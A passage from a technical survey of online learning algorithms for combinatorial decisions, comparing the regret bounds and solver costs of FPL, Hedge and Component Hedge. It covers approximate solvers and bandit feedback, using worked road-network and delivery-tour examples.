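
Hazan and Kale (2012), in *Projection-free Online Learning*, avoid the projection by building x from the routes the solver returns. Each round the driver gives the solver the vector ηC + 2(x − x₁) in place of travel times, where C is the total costs so far and x₁ is the starting point. The first term favours roads with low total costs, and the second discourages roads that x already uses more than x₁ did. The solver returns a route v, and the driver replaces x with (1 − σ)x + σv for a small σ. Since x is now a weighted average of known routes, the driver can draw one of them directly, without decomposing x.

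This takes one solver call per round, but the regret is of order T^(3/4). For a million trips, that is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for √T. In the road network, multiplying T^(3/4) by the Euclidean diameter and the length of the largest cost vector gives about 1.4 million, before any constant factor.

Garber and Hazan's *A Linearly Convergent Conditional Gradient Algorithm with Applications to Online and Stochastic Optimization* (2016) recovers √T regret, still with one solver call per round, when the hull is a polytope, as it is for any finite set of actions. Each step shifts weight from the worst routes in the current average to a new one, which keeps x from moving too far. The constant in the regret bound depends on the shape of the polytope and can be large.

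There is little reason to use either method for linear costs, because FPL is simpler and already has √T regret with one solver call. They are useful when costs are convex but not linear, such as when a fleet manager divides many vans among routes and each road slows down as more of the vans use it.

### How much of the gap is real

The ten-stage network is ten separate problems. The solver picks the road with the lowest noisy total in each stage, and the noise on different roads is independent, so FPL on the network is the same as ten copies of FPL with ten actions each. Hedge splits up in the same way, because it weights each path by the product of its road weights, which makes the choices in different stages independent. The total regret is the sum of the regrets in the ten stages, so each method's bound can be applied to one stage at a time.

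| Method | Bound for the whole network | Bound stage by stage |
|---|---|---|
| FPL, uniform noise | 283,000 | 89,000 |
| FPL, exponential noise | 115,000 | 36,000 |
| Hedge over routes | 34,000 | 10,700 |
| Component Hedge | 21,500 | 10,700 |

The second row uses Neu and Bartók's theorem that FPL with exponential noise has regret of at most 2m√(mT(1 + ln(n/m))).

Analyzing each stage separately lowers the bound by a factor of √10 in each of the first three rows. This part of the gap comes from the analysis, though the learner has to retune the method to benefit fully. The standard analysis of Hedge allows a single stage to change a route's cost by 10, even though each road costs at most 1, so the learning rate it gives is √10 times too small. Even with that learning rate, the regret in this network is at most about 18,700.

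Hedge and Component Hedge have the same stage-by-stage bound because they are the same algorithm here. Both multiply the weights in a stage and rescale them to sum to 1.

A factor of 3.4 remains between FPL with exponential noise and Hedge, and the driver can remove it by drawing the noise from another distribution. Koolen and colleagues note that, on a plain list of actions, FPL is exactly Hedge when its noise is the logarithm of an exponential random variable. For the road network, the driver adds (1/η) ln E to each road's total, where E is exponential with mean 1 and 1/η is about 233. This achieves the bound of 10,700 with only a shortest-path solver. The typical size of this noise is about 300, whereas Kalai and Vempala's setting spreads the noise evenly over a range of 7,071.

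No algorithm can do much better. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each road's loss to 0 or 1 each day. Every learner then loses 5 per trip on average. Over a million trips, the total loss on a road has a standard deviation of 500, and the best of ten roads is typically about 770 below the mean. Any learner's regret over ten stages is therefore typically about 7,700. Audibert and colleagues use the same design, with several lists of actions played in parallel, to show that Component Hedge's regret is of the best possible order.

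So in this network the difference between 283,000 and 10,700 comes from the analysis and the choice of noise, not from the idea of perturbing the totals. The same holds for a buyer who can choose any subset of 30 items with additive payoffs, since each item is a separate yes-or-no decision. *Exponential Weights on the Hypercube in Polynomial Time* shows that Hedge, mirror descent and a version of FPL coincide when every subset is allowed, and removes a factor of √n from the earlier bound for Hedge.

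### Where the algorithms really differ

When the components can't be separated like this, Hedge can be worse than Component Hedge, whatever learning rate Hedge uses. Audibert and colleagues prove this with an action set in which the learner makes two decisions: it chooses half of the first n/2 components, and one of two blocks of n/4 components each. If an opponent assigns losses to the two blocks in alternate rounds, each round changes Hedge's odds between them by a factor of e^(ηn/4), so a learner with a large η reacts too strongly to the last round. With a small η, Hedge is too slow to find the best components in the first half. Component Hedge changes the odds between the blocks by a factor of only e^η, so one learning rate suits both decisions.

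Hedge's regret on this set is at least 0.01 · n^(3/2) · √T for some sequence of costs, while Component Hedge's is at most about 0.59 · n · √T. With these constants, Hedge's lower bound exceeds Component Hedge's upper bound only if there are more than about 3,500 components, so the bounds don't show which algorithm has lower worst-case regret on smaller problems.

Fan, Maiti and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* that, for any set of zero-one actions, no algorithm can improve on Hedge's regret by more than a factor of order √(log n). This is much more favourable to Hedge than the result of Audibert and colleagues, but the two are compatible because the limits on the opponent differ. Audibert and colleagues let each component's loss be as large as 1, whereas Fan and colleagues limit only the total loss of an action, so an opponent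 may put all of it on one component.

Under the second rule, the opponent in the road network could devote 100,000 trips to each stage, charging 0 or 10 at random for the roads in that stage and nothing for the others. Any learner would then have a regret of about 24,300, so the Hedge bound of 34,000 is close to the best possible. A buyer who knows a limit on each item's price can switch from Hedge to Component Hedge and use its sharper bounds, but has less to gain from switching if they know only a limit on the whole bundle's cost.

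Fan and colleagues also prove that, for networks without loops, mirror descent with a suitable entropy produces the same probabilities as Hedge in every round, so the choice between exponential weights and gradient steps can depend only on how to do the computation. But for sets of m items out of n, with m between log n and √n, Hedge loses the full factor of √(log n), and they give a mirror-descent method that avoids this loss.

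How good FPL can be in general is less clear. Neu and Bartók's bound matches the usual one for Hedge up to a constant but is a factor of √m above the best possible, and they leave open whether better noise or a better proof could remove that factor. Cohen and Hazan (2015), in *Following the Perturbed Leader for Online Structured Learning*, prove a lower bound on the regret of a large class of FPL algorithms with log-concave noise, which includes uniform, exponential and normal noise. Fan and colleagues still listed a near-optimal FPL as an open problem in 2025. *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (2026) obtains √T regret with normal noise that adapts during play, but the result is for bandit feedback.

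### Which method to use

A learner who has only a solver should first check whether the problem splits into independent parts, then use FPL with exponential rather than uniform noise. If a dynamic programme can sum the weights of all actions, Hedge is about as fast and usually has a better bound. Component Hedge is worth its extra computation when the hull has a short description, each component's loss has a known limit and there is enough time between rounds. If the learner is also penalised for changing its action, the random-walk version of FPL is a better choice. Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2015), in *Random-Walk Perturbations for Online Combinatorial Optimization*, prove near-optimal bounds on both its regret and its number of switches.

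The bounds below assume N possible actions, each made up of m of the n components, with each component's loss between 0 and 1. The bound for Component Hedge also assumes the even starting point described above.

| What the learner has | Method | Work per round | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solver only | FPL with exponential noise | One solver call | 2m√(mT(1 + ln(n/m))) |
| A dynamic programme that sums over actions | Hedge | One pass through the programme | m√(T ln N / 2) |
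| A short description of the hull | Component Hedge | A projection and a decomposition | m√(2T ln(n/m)) + m ln(n/m) |
| A solver only, with convex costs that are not linear | Projection-free gradient steps | One solver call | Order T^(3/4), or √T with Garber and Hazan's step |

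## Learning with a solver that is only approximately right

Every method so far requires solving a one-shot problem exactly, by computing a minimum, a sum over actions or a projection. For many action sets this problem is NP-hard, and no fast exact method is known. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms*, by Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, gives two examples. A delivery company that serves the same customers every day wants the quickest tour through all of them. A firm with a fixed list of tasks wants the cheapest group of vendors who can together do them all, which is the weighted set cover problem.

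Fast approximate solvers exist for both tour and covering problems. An α-approximate solver returns an action whose loss is at most α times the minimum. Garber (2017), in *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms*, cites a solver with α = 1.5 for tours and one with α of about 1 + ln m for covering m tasks.

A learner with such a solver can aim for low α-regret,

R_α(T) = Σₜ xₜ · cₜ − α · min over x in X of x · (c₁ + … + c_T).

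For payoffs, α is below 1, and the α-regret is α times the payoff of the best fixed action minus the learner's own payoff. (Kakade and colleagues and Garber divide by T, so the totals below are T times their figures.)

Low α-regret is a much weaker guarantee than low regret. Suppose the best fixed tour takes 50,000 hours over 10,000 trips. With α = 1.5, a learner that takes 75,000 hours has zero α-regret, but its ordinary regret is 25,000 hours and grows in proportion to the number of trips.

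### Why the ratio is hard to beat

If the one-shot problem is hard to approximate within a factor better than α, no fast learner can guarantee a better factor online. Suppose a fast learner had low β-regret for some β below α. We could take any instance of the one-shot problem and give the learner its cost vector in every round. After enough rounds, the learner's average cost would be at most slightly above β times the minimum, so at least one action it played would cost no more than that. Choosing the lowest-cost action it played would therefore solve the one-shot problem to within a factor better than α, which we assumed to be hard.

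*Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025) applies this argument to a payoff problem that is NP-hard to approximate beyond 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum. A polynomial-time learner with low ordinary regret would reach 90% of the maximum, so unless P = NP, the regret of every polynomial-time learner grows in proportion to T. *Online Two-Stage Submodular Maximization* (2025) measures its algorithm by α-regret for the same reason.

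The obstacle is only computing time, since exponential weights over a full list of tours would still have low ordinary regret.

Even when the one-shot problem is easy, a learner that can find actions only through the solver is limited to the actions the solver returns. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, describe a solver that always returns an action with cost α when another has cost 1. This solver satisfies the definition of an α-approximation, but the learner never discovers the action with cost 1.

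### How following the leader breaks

Kakade and colleagues show that simply replacing FPL's exact solver with an approximate one can fail badly. One version of their example has nine options and 1,000 rounds, split into equal phases as in *Paper 1 Quiz* (2008), a student test on Kalai and Vempala's paper. In the first 100 rounds, every option has a loss of 1. In the next 100, option 1 has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0. For the 100 rounds after that, only option 2 has a loss of 1, and so on up to option 9. Each option's total loss is 200.

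In the rounds where only option 4 costs 1, its past total is between 100 and 199, and the leader's total is 100. Option 4 is within a factor of two of the leader throughout, so a 2-approximate solver may return it every time. If the solver does the same in every phase, the learner incurs a cost of 1 in each of the 1,000 rounds. Twice the cost of the best option is 400, so the 2-regret is 600, and with longer phases it grows in proportion to T.

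Adding noise doesn't fix this. Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the recommended noise here is up to about 67 per option. After the first 100 rounds, no noisy total is below 100, and the noisy total of the option that currently costs 1 is at most 266. Since 266 is less than three times 100, a 3-approximate solver may still return that option every time. The learner's total cost is then 1,000, while three times the best cost is 600. In longer runs the noise is smaller relative to the totals, so a solver with a ratio only slightly above 2 can fail in the same way.

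With an approximate solver, the FPL proof fails at the be-the-leader step. The upper bound on the cost of round t rises from Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁ to αLₜ − Lₜ₋₁, where Lₜ is again the lowest total cost after t rounds, and the extra (α − 1)Lₜ can recur in every round.

Kakade and colleagues show that a real solver can also choose this badly. They construct a sequence on which the standard greedy method for set cover fails. This method repeatedly hires the vendor with the lowest cost per task not yet covered. The n vendors come in pairs, and the two vendors in a pair divide all the tasks between them. Pair 1 splits the tasks 40% to 60%, and each later pair splits them more evenly. Two vendors from different pairs together cover at most 90% of the tasks.

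There are n/2 phases of equal length. In phase 0, every vendor charges 1. In phase j, the smaller vendors in pairs 1 to j and the larger vendors in pairs 1 to j − 1 charge 1, and all other vendors charge 0.

Suppose the firm runs the greedy method on past totals. In phase j, its first choice is either the larger vendor in pair j, who is free, or an even larger vendor, who now charges 1. If it picks the free vendor, only that vendor's partner can do all the remaining tasks alone. The partner has just started charging 1, but its past total is still close to everyone else's, so the greedy method hires it for at least the first tenth of the phase. Either way, the firm pays at least 1 in each of those rounds, whereas the most even pair charges nothing after phase 0.

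On average, the firm pays at least 0.1 + 3.8/n per round, while the best fixed pair costs 4/n. With 1,000 vendors and 4,995 tasks, these amounts are about 0.104 and 0.004. The firm therefore pays about 26 times the best fixed cost, even though the greedy method's cost on any single problem is at most about 9.5 times the optimum.

### Approximations that are safe

FPL does work with some kinds of approximate solver, and it is worth checking for these before turning to anything slower.

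Some problems have a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, a solver that can reach any ratio 1 + δ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/δ. After t rounds, an action's total may be of order t, so a solver with a 1% error can choose an action whose total is worse than the best by about t/100. The learner therefore has to reduce δ over time, and Garber warns that this may make the running time prohibitive.

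A coordinate-wise guarantee is also enough, meaning that the solver's answer is within a factor α of an optimal answer in every component, not just in total cost. Whatever costs come next, the learner's cost is then at most α times what it would have been with the exact solver, so the whole FPL guarantee is multiplied by α. Kalai and Vempala noticed that the Goemans–Williamson algorithm has this property. It divides a network in two to cut links of high total weight, and achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum total.

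The third safe kind is a solver that optimises exactly over a restricted set of actions. Suppose that, for every possible cost vector, the best action in a smaller set X′ costs at most α times the best action in X. FPL with an exact solver for X′ has low ordinary regret against X′, so

learner's cost ≤ (best total in X′) + regret ≤ α · (best total in X) + regret.

The α-regret against the full set is therefore at most the ordinary regret against the restricted set. Kakade and colleagues credit Balcan and Blum with this observation.

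For example, suppose a company plans a delivery tour from one depot to 20 customers, with a road between every two of the 21 places. There are 210 roads, each taking between 0 and 1 units of time. A minimum spanning tree is the set of roads that connects all the places with the least total time, and it is easy to compute. Driving each of its 20 roads once in each direction visits every customer and takes twice the tree's total time. Any tour also connects all the places, so it takes at least as long as the tree's total time. Driving the tree in both directions therefore takes at most twice as long as the best tour.

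The company can therefore run FPL on spanning trees. With exponential noise, Neu and Bartók's bound limits the 2-regret over 10,000 trips to about 65,500, out of a possible 400,000. Each trip requires one tree computation.

The usual 1.5-approximate solver for tours doesn't fit this pattern, because it first picks a tree and then the extra roads that turn the tree into a tour. The company would still like to use it, because going from a ratio of 2 to 1.5 lowers the guaranteed cost by half the cost of the best tour. That saving grows in proportion to T, while the regret term grows only like √T, so a better ratio eventually matters more than a smaller regret bound.

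### Gradient steps with an approximate solver

Kakade and colleagues' algorithm works with any α-approximate solver for linear costs. Let K be the convex hull of the actions, and let αK be K with every point multiplied by α. For non-negative costs, the lowest cost in αK is α times the lowest cost in K, so the solver's action costs no more than any point of αK. An online gradient method with low ordinary regret against αK would therefore have low α-regret against K.

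Two things stand in the way. The gradient method needs projections onto αK, which an approximate solver cannot compute exactly, and the points it produces are generally not actions that anyone can play. The learner deals with both by keeping a point x, which may be infeasible, together with a random action s whose expected cost is never higher than the cost of x. It plays s, sees the cost vector c, and then

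1. takes a gradient step to z = x − ηc;
2. calls an extended oracle with the direction x − z, which returns a point y and an action a;
3. stops if x · (x − z) ≤ y · (x − z) + δ;
4. otherwise replaces x with (1 − λ)x + λy, replaces s with a with probability λ, and goes back to step 2 with the same z.

The inner product of the point y with x − z is no higher than that of any point in αK, and the loss of the action a is never higher than that of y. When the loop stops, the learner plays the current s in the next round.

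When the loop stops, the plane through x perpendicular to the line from z to x separates z from all of αK, up to a small error. Replacing z with x therefore increases the squared distance to any point in αK by at most 2δ. The gradient method needs only this property from a projection, so it still works if x lies outside αK.

Step 4 keeps the expected cost of the action s at or below that of the point x. This holds before the step, and a costs no more than y, so it still holds after the step mixes s with a in the same proportions as x with y.

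The extended oracle is needed because the direction v = x − z may have negative entries, and many approximate solvers work only with non-negative costs. The oracle replaces the negative entries of v with zeros and gives the result to the solver, which returns an action a. The oracle then adds a vector of length (α + 1)R to a to get y, where R is the greatest length of an action vector. The added vector has no negative entries and is non-zero only where v is negative, so the cost of y is at least that of a for any non-negative costs. The addition also makes y · v no greater than the product of v with any point in αK.

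For example, suppose the actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), α is 2 and v is (3, −4). The solver receives (3, 0) and must return (0, 1), since that action costs nothing. The oracle adds 3 to the second entry, which gives y = (0, 4) and y · v = −16, while the lowest value of x · v for any x in αK is −8. The learner can't play (0, 4), but it can play (0, 1), which never costs more.

### The bound and its price

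The proof follows the distance from x to the point x*, which is α times the best fixed action and so lies in αK. Let W be the greatest length of a cost vector. Writing xₜ for the learner's point in round t, the gradient step and the approximate projection together give

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − x*‖² − 2η · cₜ · (xₜ − x*) + η²W² + 2δ.

So whenever xₜ costs more than x*, the next point moves closer to x*, apart from the two small terms at the end. The starting distance is at most (α + 1)R. Adding up all the rounds and rearranging gives

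Σₜ cₜ · (xₜ − x*) ≤ (α + 1)²R²/(2η) + ηW²T/2 + δT/η.

With η = (α + 1)R/(W√T), the first two terms add up to (α + 1)RW√T. With δ = (α + 1)R²/T, the last one is RW√T. The learner's actions cost no more in expectation than the points xₜ, so the expected α-regret is at most

(α + 2)RW√T.

The same bound holds over every window of T consecutive rounds, including windows that start late in a longer run.

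Kakade and colleagues prove the guarantee for oblivious opponents. Their learner often keeps an action from one round to the next, which, like reusing the noise in FPL, is risky against adaptive opponents. The learner can avoid this risk by storing the actions and their probabilities and drawing a new action independently each round. If the solver is also deterministic, the points xₜ depend only on past costs. The distance argument works for any sequence of costs, so the guarantee then extends to adaptive opponents.

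The price is the number of solver calls. Every pass through the loop that doesn't end it reduces ‖x − z‖² by at least λδ, and this squared distance starts at no more than η²W². With the value of λ that Kakade and colleagues use, there are at most

4(α + 2)²T

calls per round. For α = 2 and T = 10,000, that is 640,000 calls in each round and 6.4 billion over the whole run. With a solver that takes a millisecond, the learner might need almost eleven minutes between rounds. This is polynomial time, but it is far too slow for most auctions.

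### Fewer solver calls

A learner may need this many calls if its regret bound depends only on the lengths of the vectors and not on the number of components. In *Sharp Oracle–Regret Tradeoffs for Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization*, Aggarwal (2026) proves a lower bound on the calls such a learner needs with an exact solver and convex losses. Regret of order √T takes on the order of T² calls in total, as with Kakade and colleagues' algorithm. With one call per round, the best possible regret is of order T^(3/4). The result doesn't cover the special case of linear costs. In that case, FPL achieves regret of order √T with one exact call per round, but its regret bound depends on the number of components.

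Garber reduces the number of oracle calls by letting it depend on the number of components d. Given a point, his method uses the ellipsoid algorithm, a standard way of searching a convex region, to find either a mixture of the oracle's answers that is very close to the point or a plane that separates the point from αK. If it finds a mixture, the learner can play the corresponding mixture of actions. If it finds a plane, it moves the point a little way towards αK and tries again. A single round may take many attempts, but the average per round is low because each attempt leaves the point closer to αK and the next round starts from there.

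Garber's method has α-regret of order T^(2/3) and makes on the order of d² log T calls per round on average. It can also reach α-regret of order √T with √T times as many calls. Kakade and colleagues' algorithm would need on the order of T^(2/3) calls per round even for regret of order T^(2/3).

Garber asked whether a learner could have near-optimal regret with only logarithmically many calls per round. Hazan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle*, show that it can. Their main algorithm has α-regret of at most

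αRW(√T + 1)

with on the order of d log T calls per round.

The improvement comes from choosing the solver's inputs more carefully. The learner tracks the set of cost vectors for which its current point might still be cheaper than all the actions found so far, and gives the solver that set's centre of mass. Whatever the solver returns, the learner can rule out at least 18% of the set's volume, moving the point if necessary. After about d log T calls, the remaining set is so small that some mixture of the actions found costs almost no more than the point under any permitted costs. All the inputs are non-negative, so the learner doesn't need the extended oracle. With 10 components and 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 781 calls per round.

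The guarantees below are for the delivery company over 10,000 trips, with 210 roads and a 2-approximate solver based on doubled trees. They assume that no tour vector is longer than that of a doubled tree.

| Method | Solver calls per trip | Bound on 2-regret |
|---|---|---|
| FPL on spanning trees | 1 | 65,500 |
| Kakade and colleagues | up to 640,000 | 51,800 |
| Hazan and colleagues | up to about 16,400 | 26,200 |

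Garber's method saves little here, because d² ln T is already about 400,000 before any constant factor. It suits problems with few components and many rounds. The table leaves out the computation that Hazan and colleagues' method needs to find the centre of mass of a set in 210 dimensions. This requires random sampling, which takes polynomial time but is not quick. For this solver, the company should use FPL on trees. The other methods are worth their computation only with a solver that has a better ratio and isn't safe for FPL.

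Hazan and colleagues' second algorithm allows negative costs. It also averages on the order of d log T calls per round, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of order √(d log T). With 10 components and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 19 times as large.

Many approximate solvers have structure that these methods don't use. They are based on a relaxation, a larger convex set over which the problem is easy, and their answers are within a factor α of the minimum over that larger set. The learner can then run an ordinary low-regret method on the relaxation and convert each point into a random action whose expected loss is at most about α times as large. *Online Combinatorial Linear Optimization via a Frank-Wolfe-based Metarounding Algorithm* (Mitsuboshi, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) does this conversion with on the order of ln n/ε² solver calls per round, regardless of T, for zero-one actions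 with n components. The previous method of this type needed at least n² times as many.

However, the guarantee is only for (α + ε)-regret. With ε = 0.1 and 210 components, ln n/ε² is about 535, but the learner may incur an extra 10% of the best fixed action's total cost, which grows with T. Keeping this extra cost to order √T requires ε to shrink like 1/√T, which again makes the number of calls per round proportional to T. The method is a good choice when a slightly worse ratio is acceptable.

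All these results assume linear costs. Kakade and colleagues left other costs as an open problem, and later work covers some cases. *Online Learning via Offline Greedy Algorithms* (2021) converts greedy approximation algorithms into online ones, with applications that include setting reserve prices, the lowest prices at which a seller will sell. Garber and Massalha reuse the extended oracle for a learner who wants the averages of several costs, such as time and fuel, to end up in a target region. If the learner's action set is the only set that is hard to optimise over, the averages approach α times some point of the target region, or something better, and the learner makes on the order of T² solver calls in total. *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with approximate regret of order √T for a class of non-linear losses.

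## Learning when only part of the outcome is revealed

The methods so far assume that the driver learns the day's delay on all 100 roads. Most drivers find out only the delays on the roads they took (semi-bandit feedback) or only how long the whole trip lasted (bandit feedback). They can still use FPL if they replace the missing delays with estimates that are right on average.

### Weighting the costs that the learner sees

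Suppose the driver enters 0 for every road not taken. Roads that the driver rarely uses will then have low totals and look fast. Importance weighting corrects this. If the driver takes road i with probability q(i) and finds that it costs c(i), the driver records

ĉ(i) = c(i) / q(i),

and still records 0 for roads not taken. Averaged over the driver's random choice, the entry is q(i) · c(i)/q(i) + (1 − q(i)) · 0 = c(i). The recorded totals are therefore correct on average, and the driver can give them to the solver.

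The drawback is that the entries vary a lot. A road chosen with probability 0.01 and cost 0.5 adds 50 to its total on about one trip in 100 and 0 on the rest.

The driver also has to know q(i). On a network without loops, Hedge can compute these probabilities with the same kind of sums over routes that it uses to pick a route. FPL picks a route without computing them. Under FPL, q(i) is the probability that the solver's answer includes road i, which depends on the noise on all 100 roads. A formula for it exists in special cases, such as a single choice from a plain list with the noise that makes FPL identical to Hedge, but not for most action sets.

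### Counting redraws

Neu and Bartók avoid the calculation with geometric resampling, which first appeared in *An efficient algorithm for learning with semi-bandit feedback* (2013). After the trip, the driver draws new noise, adds it to the same totals as before and calls the solver again. The driver repeats this, without taking the resulting routes, until the solver returns one that includes road i, and uses the number of redraws in place of 1/q(i). Each redraw includes road i with probability q(i), so the number of redraws has a geometric distribution with mean 1/q(i).

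For example, suppose the driver takes a road with probability 0.2 and the road's loss is 0.6. The true weight is 1/0.2 = 5, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.6 = 3. The count also averages 5, so the estimate based on it averages 3. Since the driver takes the road on one trip in five, the long-run average entry is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which equals the road's actual loss.

A single count can be far from 5. It is 1 with probability 20%, which gives an estimate of 0.6, and it exceeds 10 with probability 11%, which gives an estimate above 6. This extra randomness raises the average squared entry from 1.8 with the exact weight to 3.24, but Neu and Bartók show that resampling at most doubles the bound on the variance term in the regret analysis.

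One series of redraws is enough for the whole route. The driver lists the roads taken, crosses each one off when a redraw includes it, and stops when the list is empty. Road i is on the list with probability q(i), and crossing it off then takes 1/q(i) redraws on average, so it adds at most 1 to the expected number of redraws. That number is therefore at most n, however unlikely some of the roads are. In the ten-stage network, the driver makes at most 100 extra solver calls per trip on average. On the first trip, when all the roads in a stage are equally likely, the average is about 28.

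A very unlikely road could still keep the driver waiting, so Neu and Bartók cap the count at some number M. The average entry then falls to

(1 − (1 − q)^M) · c.

With M = 10, the average entry for the road above is 0.536 instead of 0.6. This bias never makes a fixed route look worse than it is, but it makes the learner's own costs look too low, by at most q(1 − q)^M per component in each round. That amount never exceeds 1/(eM), so over n components and T rounds the cap adds at most nT/(eM) to the regret.

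The full bound on the expected regret is

m(ln(n/m) + 1)/η + 2ηmnT + nT/(eM),

where 1/η is the mean of the exponential noise. With suitable values of η and M, it is at most 3m√(2nT(ln(n/m) + 1)).

For a million trips through the ten-stage network, these values give a cap of 144 and a regret bound of about 771,000, compared with 115,000 for exponential noise and full feedback. About a third of the 771,000 comes from the cap. The average number of redraws is at most 100 whatever the cap, so the driver can raise the cap to 10,000 and reduce the bound to about 518,000. However, an occasional trip may then need thousands of solver calls.

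Neu and Bartók also give a separate proof for adaptive opponents, which is needed under limited feedback. Their theorem covers opponents who react to the learner's past actions, but it compares the learner with the action that is best on average over the learner's random choices. The action that is best for the costs that actually occur may do better. To bound the regret against that action, they replace each estimate ĉ with ln(1 + βĉ)/β for a small β, which shrinks the largest estimates. In the road network, β is about 0.0003. An estimate of 3 hardly changes, while an estimate of 3,000 becomes about 2,110. The regret is then below about 1.07 million with probability 99%.

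### How close this is to the best possible

Under semi-bandit feedback, the ten-stage network is ten separate bandit problems with ten roads each. Worst-case regret in a bandit problem with N options is at least of order √(NT). For m stages of n/m roads each, this adds up to m√(nT/m) = √(mnT), or about 31,600 for the million trips, ignoring constant factors. Neu and Bartók credit Audibert and colleagues with a mirror-descent method that achieves this rate.

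The rate for FPL with geometric resampling is m√(nT ln(n/m)), which is larger than mirror descent's by a factor of √(m ln(n/m)), or about 4.8 here. But mirror descent needs a projection and a decomposition in every round, while FPL needs only the solver. Since 2025, several papers have shown that FPL can reach the better rate on some action sets with heavier-tailed noise.

### Noise with a heavy tail

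Exponential noise with mean 1 exceeds 10 with probability 0.0045%. Noise from a Pareto distribution with shape 2 exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x², so it exceeds 10 with probability 1%. The Fréchet distribution with the same shape has almost the same tail.

Heavy-tailed noise helps because it makes the choice react less to large estimates. Suppose the solver will pick a component only if its noise exceeds 10, and an increase in the component's estimated total raises this threshold to 11. The probability of picking the component falls by 63% with exponential noise, but by 17% with Pareto noise of shape 2. If the threshold rises from 100 to 101 instead, the probability still falls by 63% with exponential noise, but by only 2% with Pareto noise. The components the learner rarely picks have the largest estimates, so it is useful for their probabilities to react less.

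The first results were for m-sets, where an action is any m of the n components, such as four advertisements from a stock of 128. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader Approaches Best-of-Both-Worlds…* (Zhan, Xin and colleagues, 2025) proves that FPL with Fréchet noise has regret of order √(mT) · (√(n ln n) + m^(5/6)). It also shows that its approach can't remove the extra factors. *Note on Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader in Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problems* (Chen and Honda, 2025) reports an error in the same group's proof of an earlier bound, which lacked the m^(5/6) term. It also proves the optimal rate √(mnT) for Pareto noise.

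*A Further Efficient Algorithm with Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees…* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) then proves the optimal rate for both kinds of noise with any shape parameter above 1. The extra factors for Fréchet noise therefore came from the earlier analysis, not from the algorithm.

These papers also ask what happens if the costs are not adversarial but independent draws from one fixed distribution. A learner rarely knows which case it faces, so it is useful to have one algorithm that does well in both. With shape 2 and a single best action, Chen and colleagues show that the regret for random costs is of order

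Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ + m³n/Δ,

where the sum is over the components outside the best action, Δᵢ is the difference between the mean cost of component i and that of the most expensive component in the best action, and Δ is the smallest of these gaps. This grows only logarithmically with T. The shape matters here. With shape 1.5 or 3, their bound for random costs grows like T^(1/4).

They also reduce the number of redraws. A component with the 50th lowest total can be among the ten chosen only if its noise is among the ten largest noise terms of the 50 components with the lowest totals, which happens with probability 10/50. The learner can therefore draw only noise that meets this condition, which takes a fifth as many redraws, and multiply the count by 5. For m-sets, the average work per round falls from order n² to order mn(ln(n/m) + 1). Ignoring constants, that is from about 16,400 to 2,300 when choosing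 four components out of 128.

In their experiments with costs from two kinds of random process, FPL had slightly higher regret than HYBRID and much higher regret than LBINFV-LS, both of which are regularisation-based methods. However, LBINFV-LS took tens of times as long as the others when n was small. With about 100 or more components, HYBRID sometimes stopped with numerical errors, while FPL ran stably.

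### Which action sets the new results cover

*A Polynomial-Time Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Matroid Semi-Bandit Problems* (Chen and Honda, 2026) extends both guarantees to matroids, structures in which a greedy method always finds the best action. The method goes through the components from best to worst and keeps each one that fits with those already kept. Examples include spanning trees and problems that require a fixed number of choices from each category, such as the ten-stage network, which requires one road from each stage.

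The proof is harder than for m-sets because whether a component fits depends on which components come before it, not just on how many. With either Pareto or Fréchet noise, the regret is of order √(mnT) for adversarial costs. When the costs are random and the noise has shape 2, the regret has the same form as for m-sets, except that Δᵢ is the extra cost of the best action that includes component i.

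The logarithmic bound can take a long time to become useful. Suppose that in every stage of the road network one road costs 0.4 on average and the other nine cost 0.5 each. Ignoring constants, the first term is about 12,400 after a million trips, but the m³n/Δ term is a million. The general bound for random costs drops below √(mnT) only after about a billion trips.

The large second term in this network comes from the analysis. If we apply the theorem to one stage at a time, as with the bounds for full feedback, the second terms add up to only 1,000. Again ignoring constants, the total bound is then about 13,400 for random costs, compared with 31,600 for adversarial costs.

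Routes through a general network do not form a matroid, because replacing one road usually breaks the route. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) covers arbitrary finite action sets in both the random and adversarial cases, but its implementation goes through every action. On a large general network, a driver with only a shortest-path solver can still use exponential noise, and Neu and Bartók's bound still applies.

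### When the learner sees only a total

With bandit feedback, the driver learns only the total travel time for a ten-road route and can't tell which road was slow. But because the total is linear in the individual road times, the totals for a few well-chosen routes determine the total for every other route.

A barycentric spanner is a set of such test actions. Every action is a weighted sum of the actions in the spanner, with all weights between −β and β. The weights are limited because large ones would turn small errors in the test actions' estimated costs into large errors in the estimates for other actions.

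Suppose a firm has three vendors, and any two of them can do all its tasks. Kakade and colleagues suggest testing each pair. If the pairs cost 8, 7 and 5, all three vendors together cost (8 + 7 + 5)/2 = 10, because each vendor is in two pairs. Subtracting each pair's cost from 10 gives the vendors' individual prices of 2, 3 and 5. In the repeated problem, the firm sees only one bill per round and prices may change between rounds, so it has to estimate these costs by testing at random.

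In each round, their learner explores with a small probability γ. When it explores, it plays one of the n spanner actions at random and estimates that action's cost as the observed cost times n/γ. The multiplier is again an importance weight, since each spanner action is tested with probability γ/n. The learner then takes one step of their full-feedback method for approximate solvers. In all other rounds, it plays its current action and ignores the observed cost.

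If each round's cost is between 0 and 1, the expected α-regret over T rounds is at most

7n(αβ)^(2/3) · T^(2/3).

The power 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of regret. Exploration adds up to γT, and the errors from having so few observations add an amount of order √(T/γ). Both are of order T^(2/3) when γ is of order T^(−1/3).

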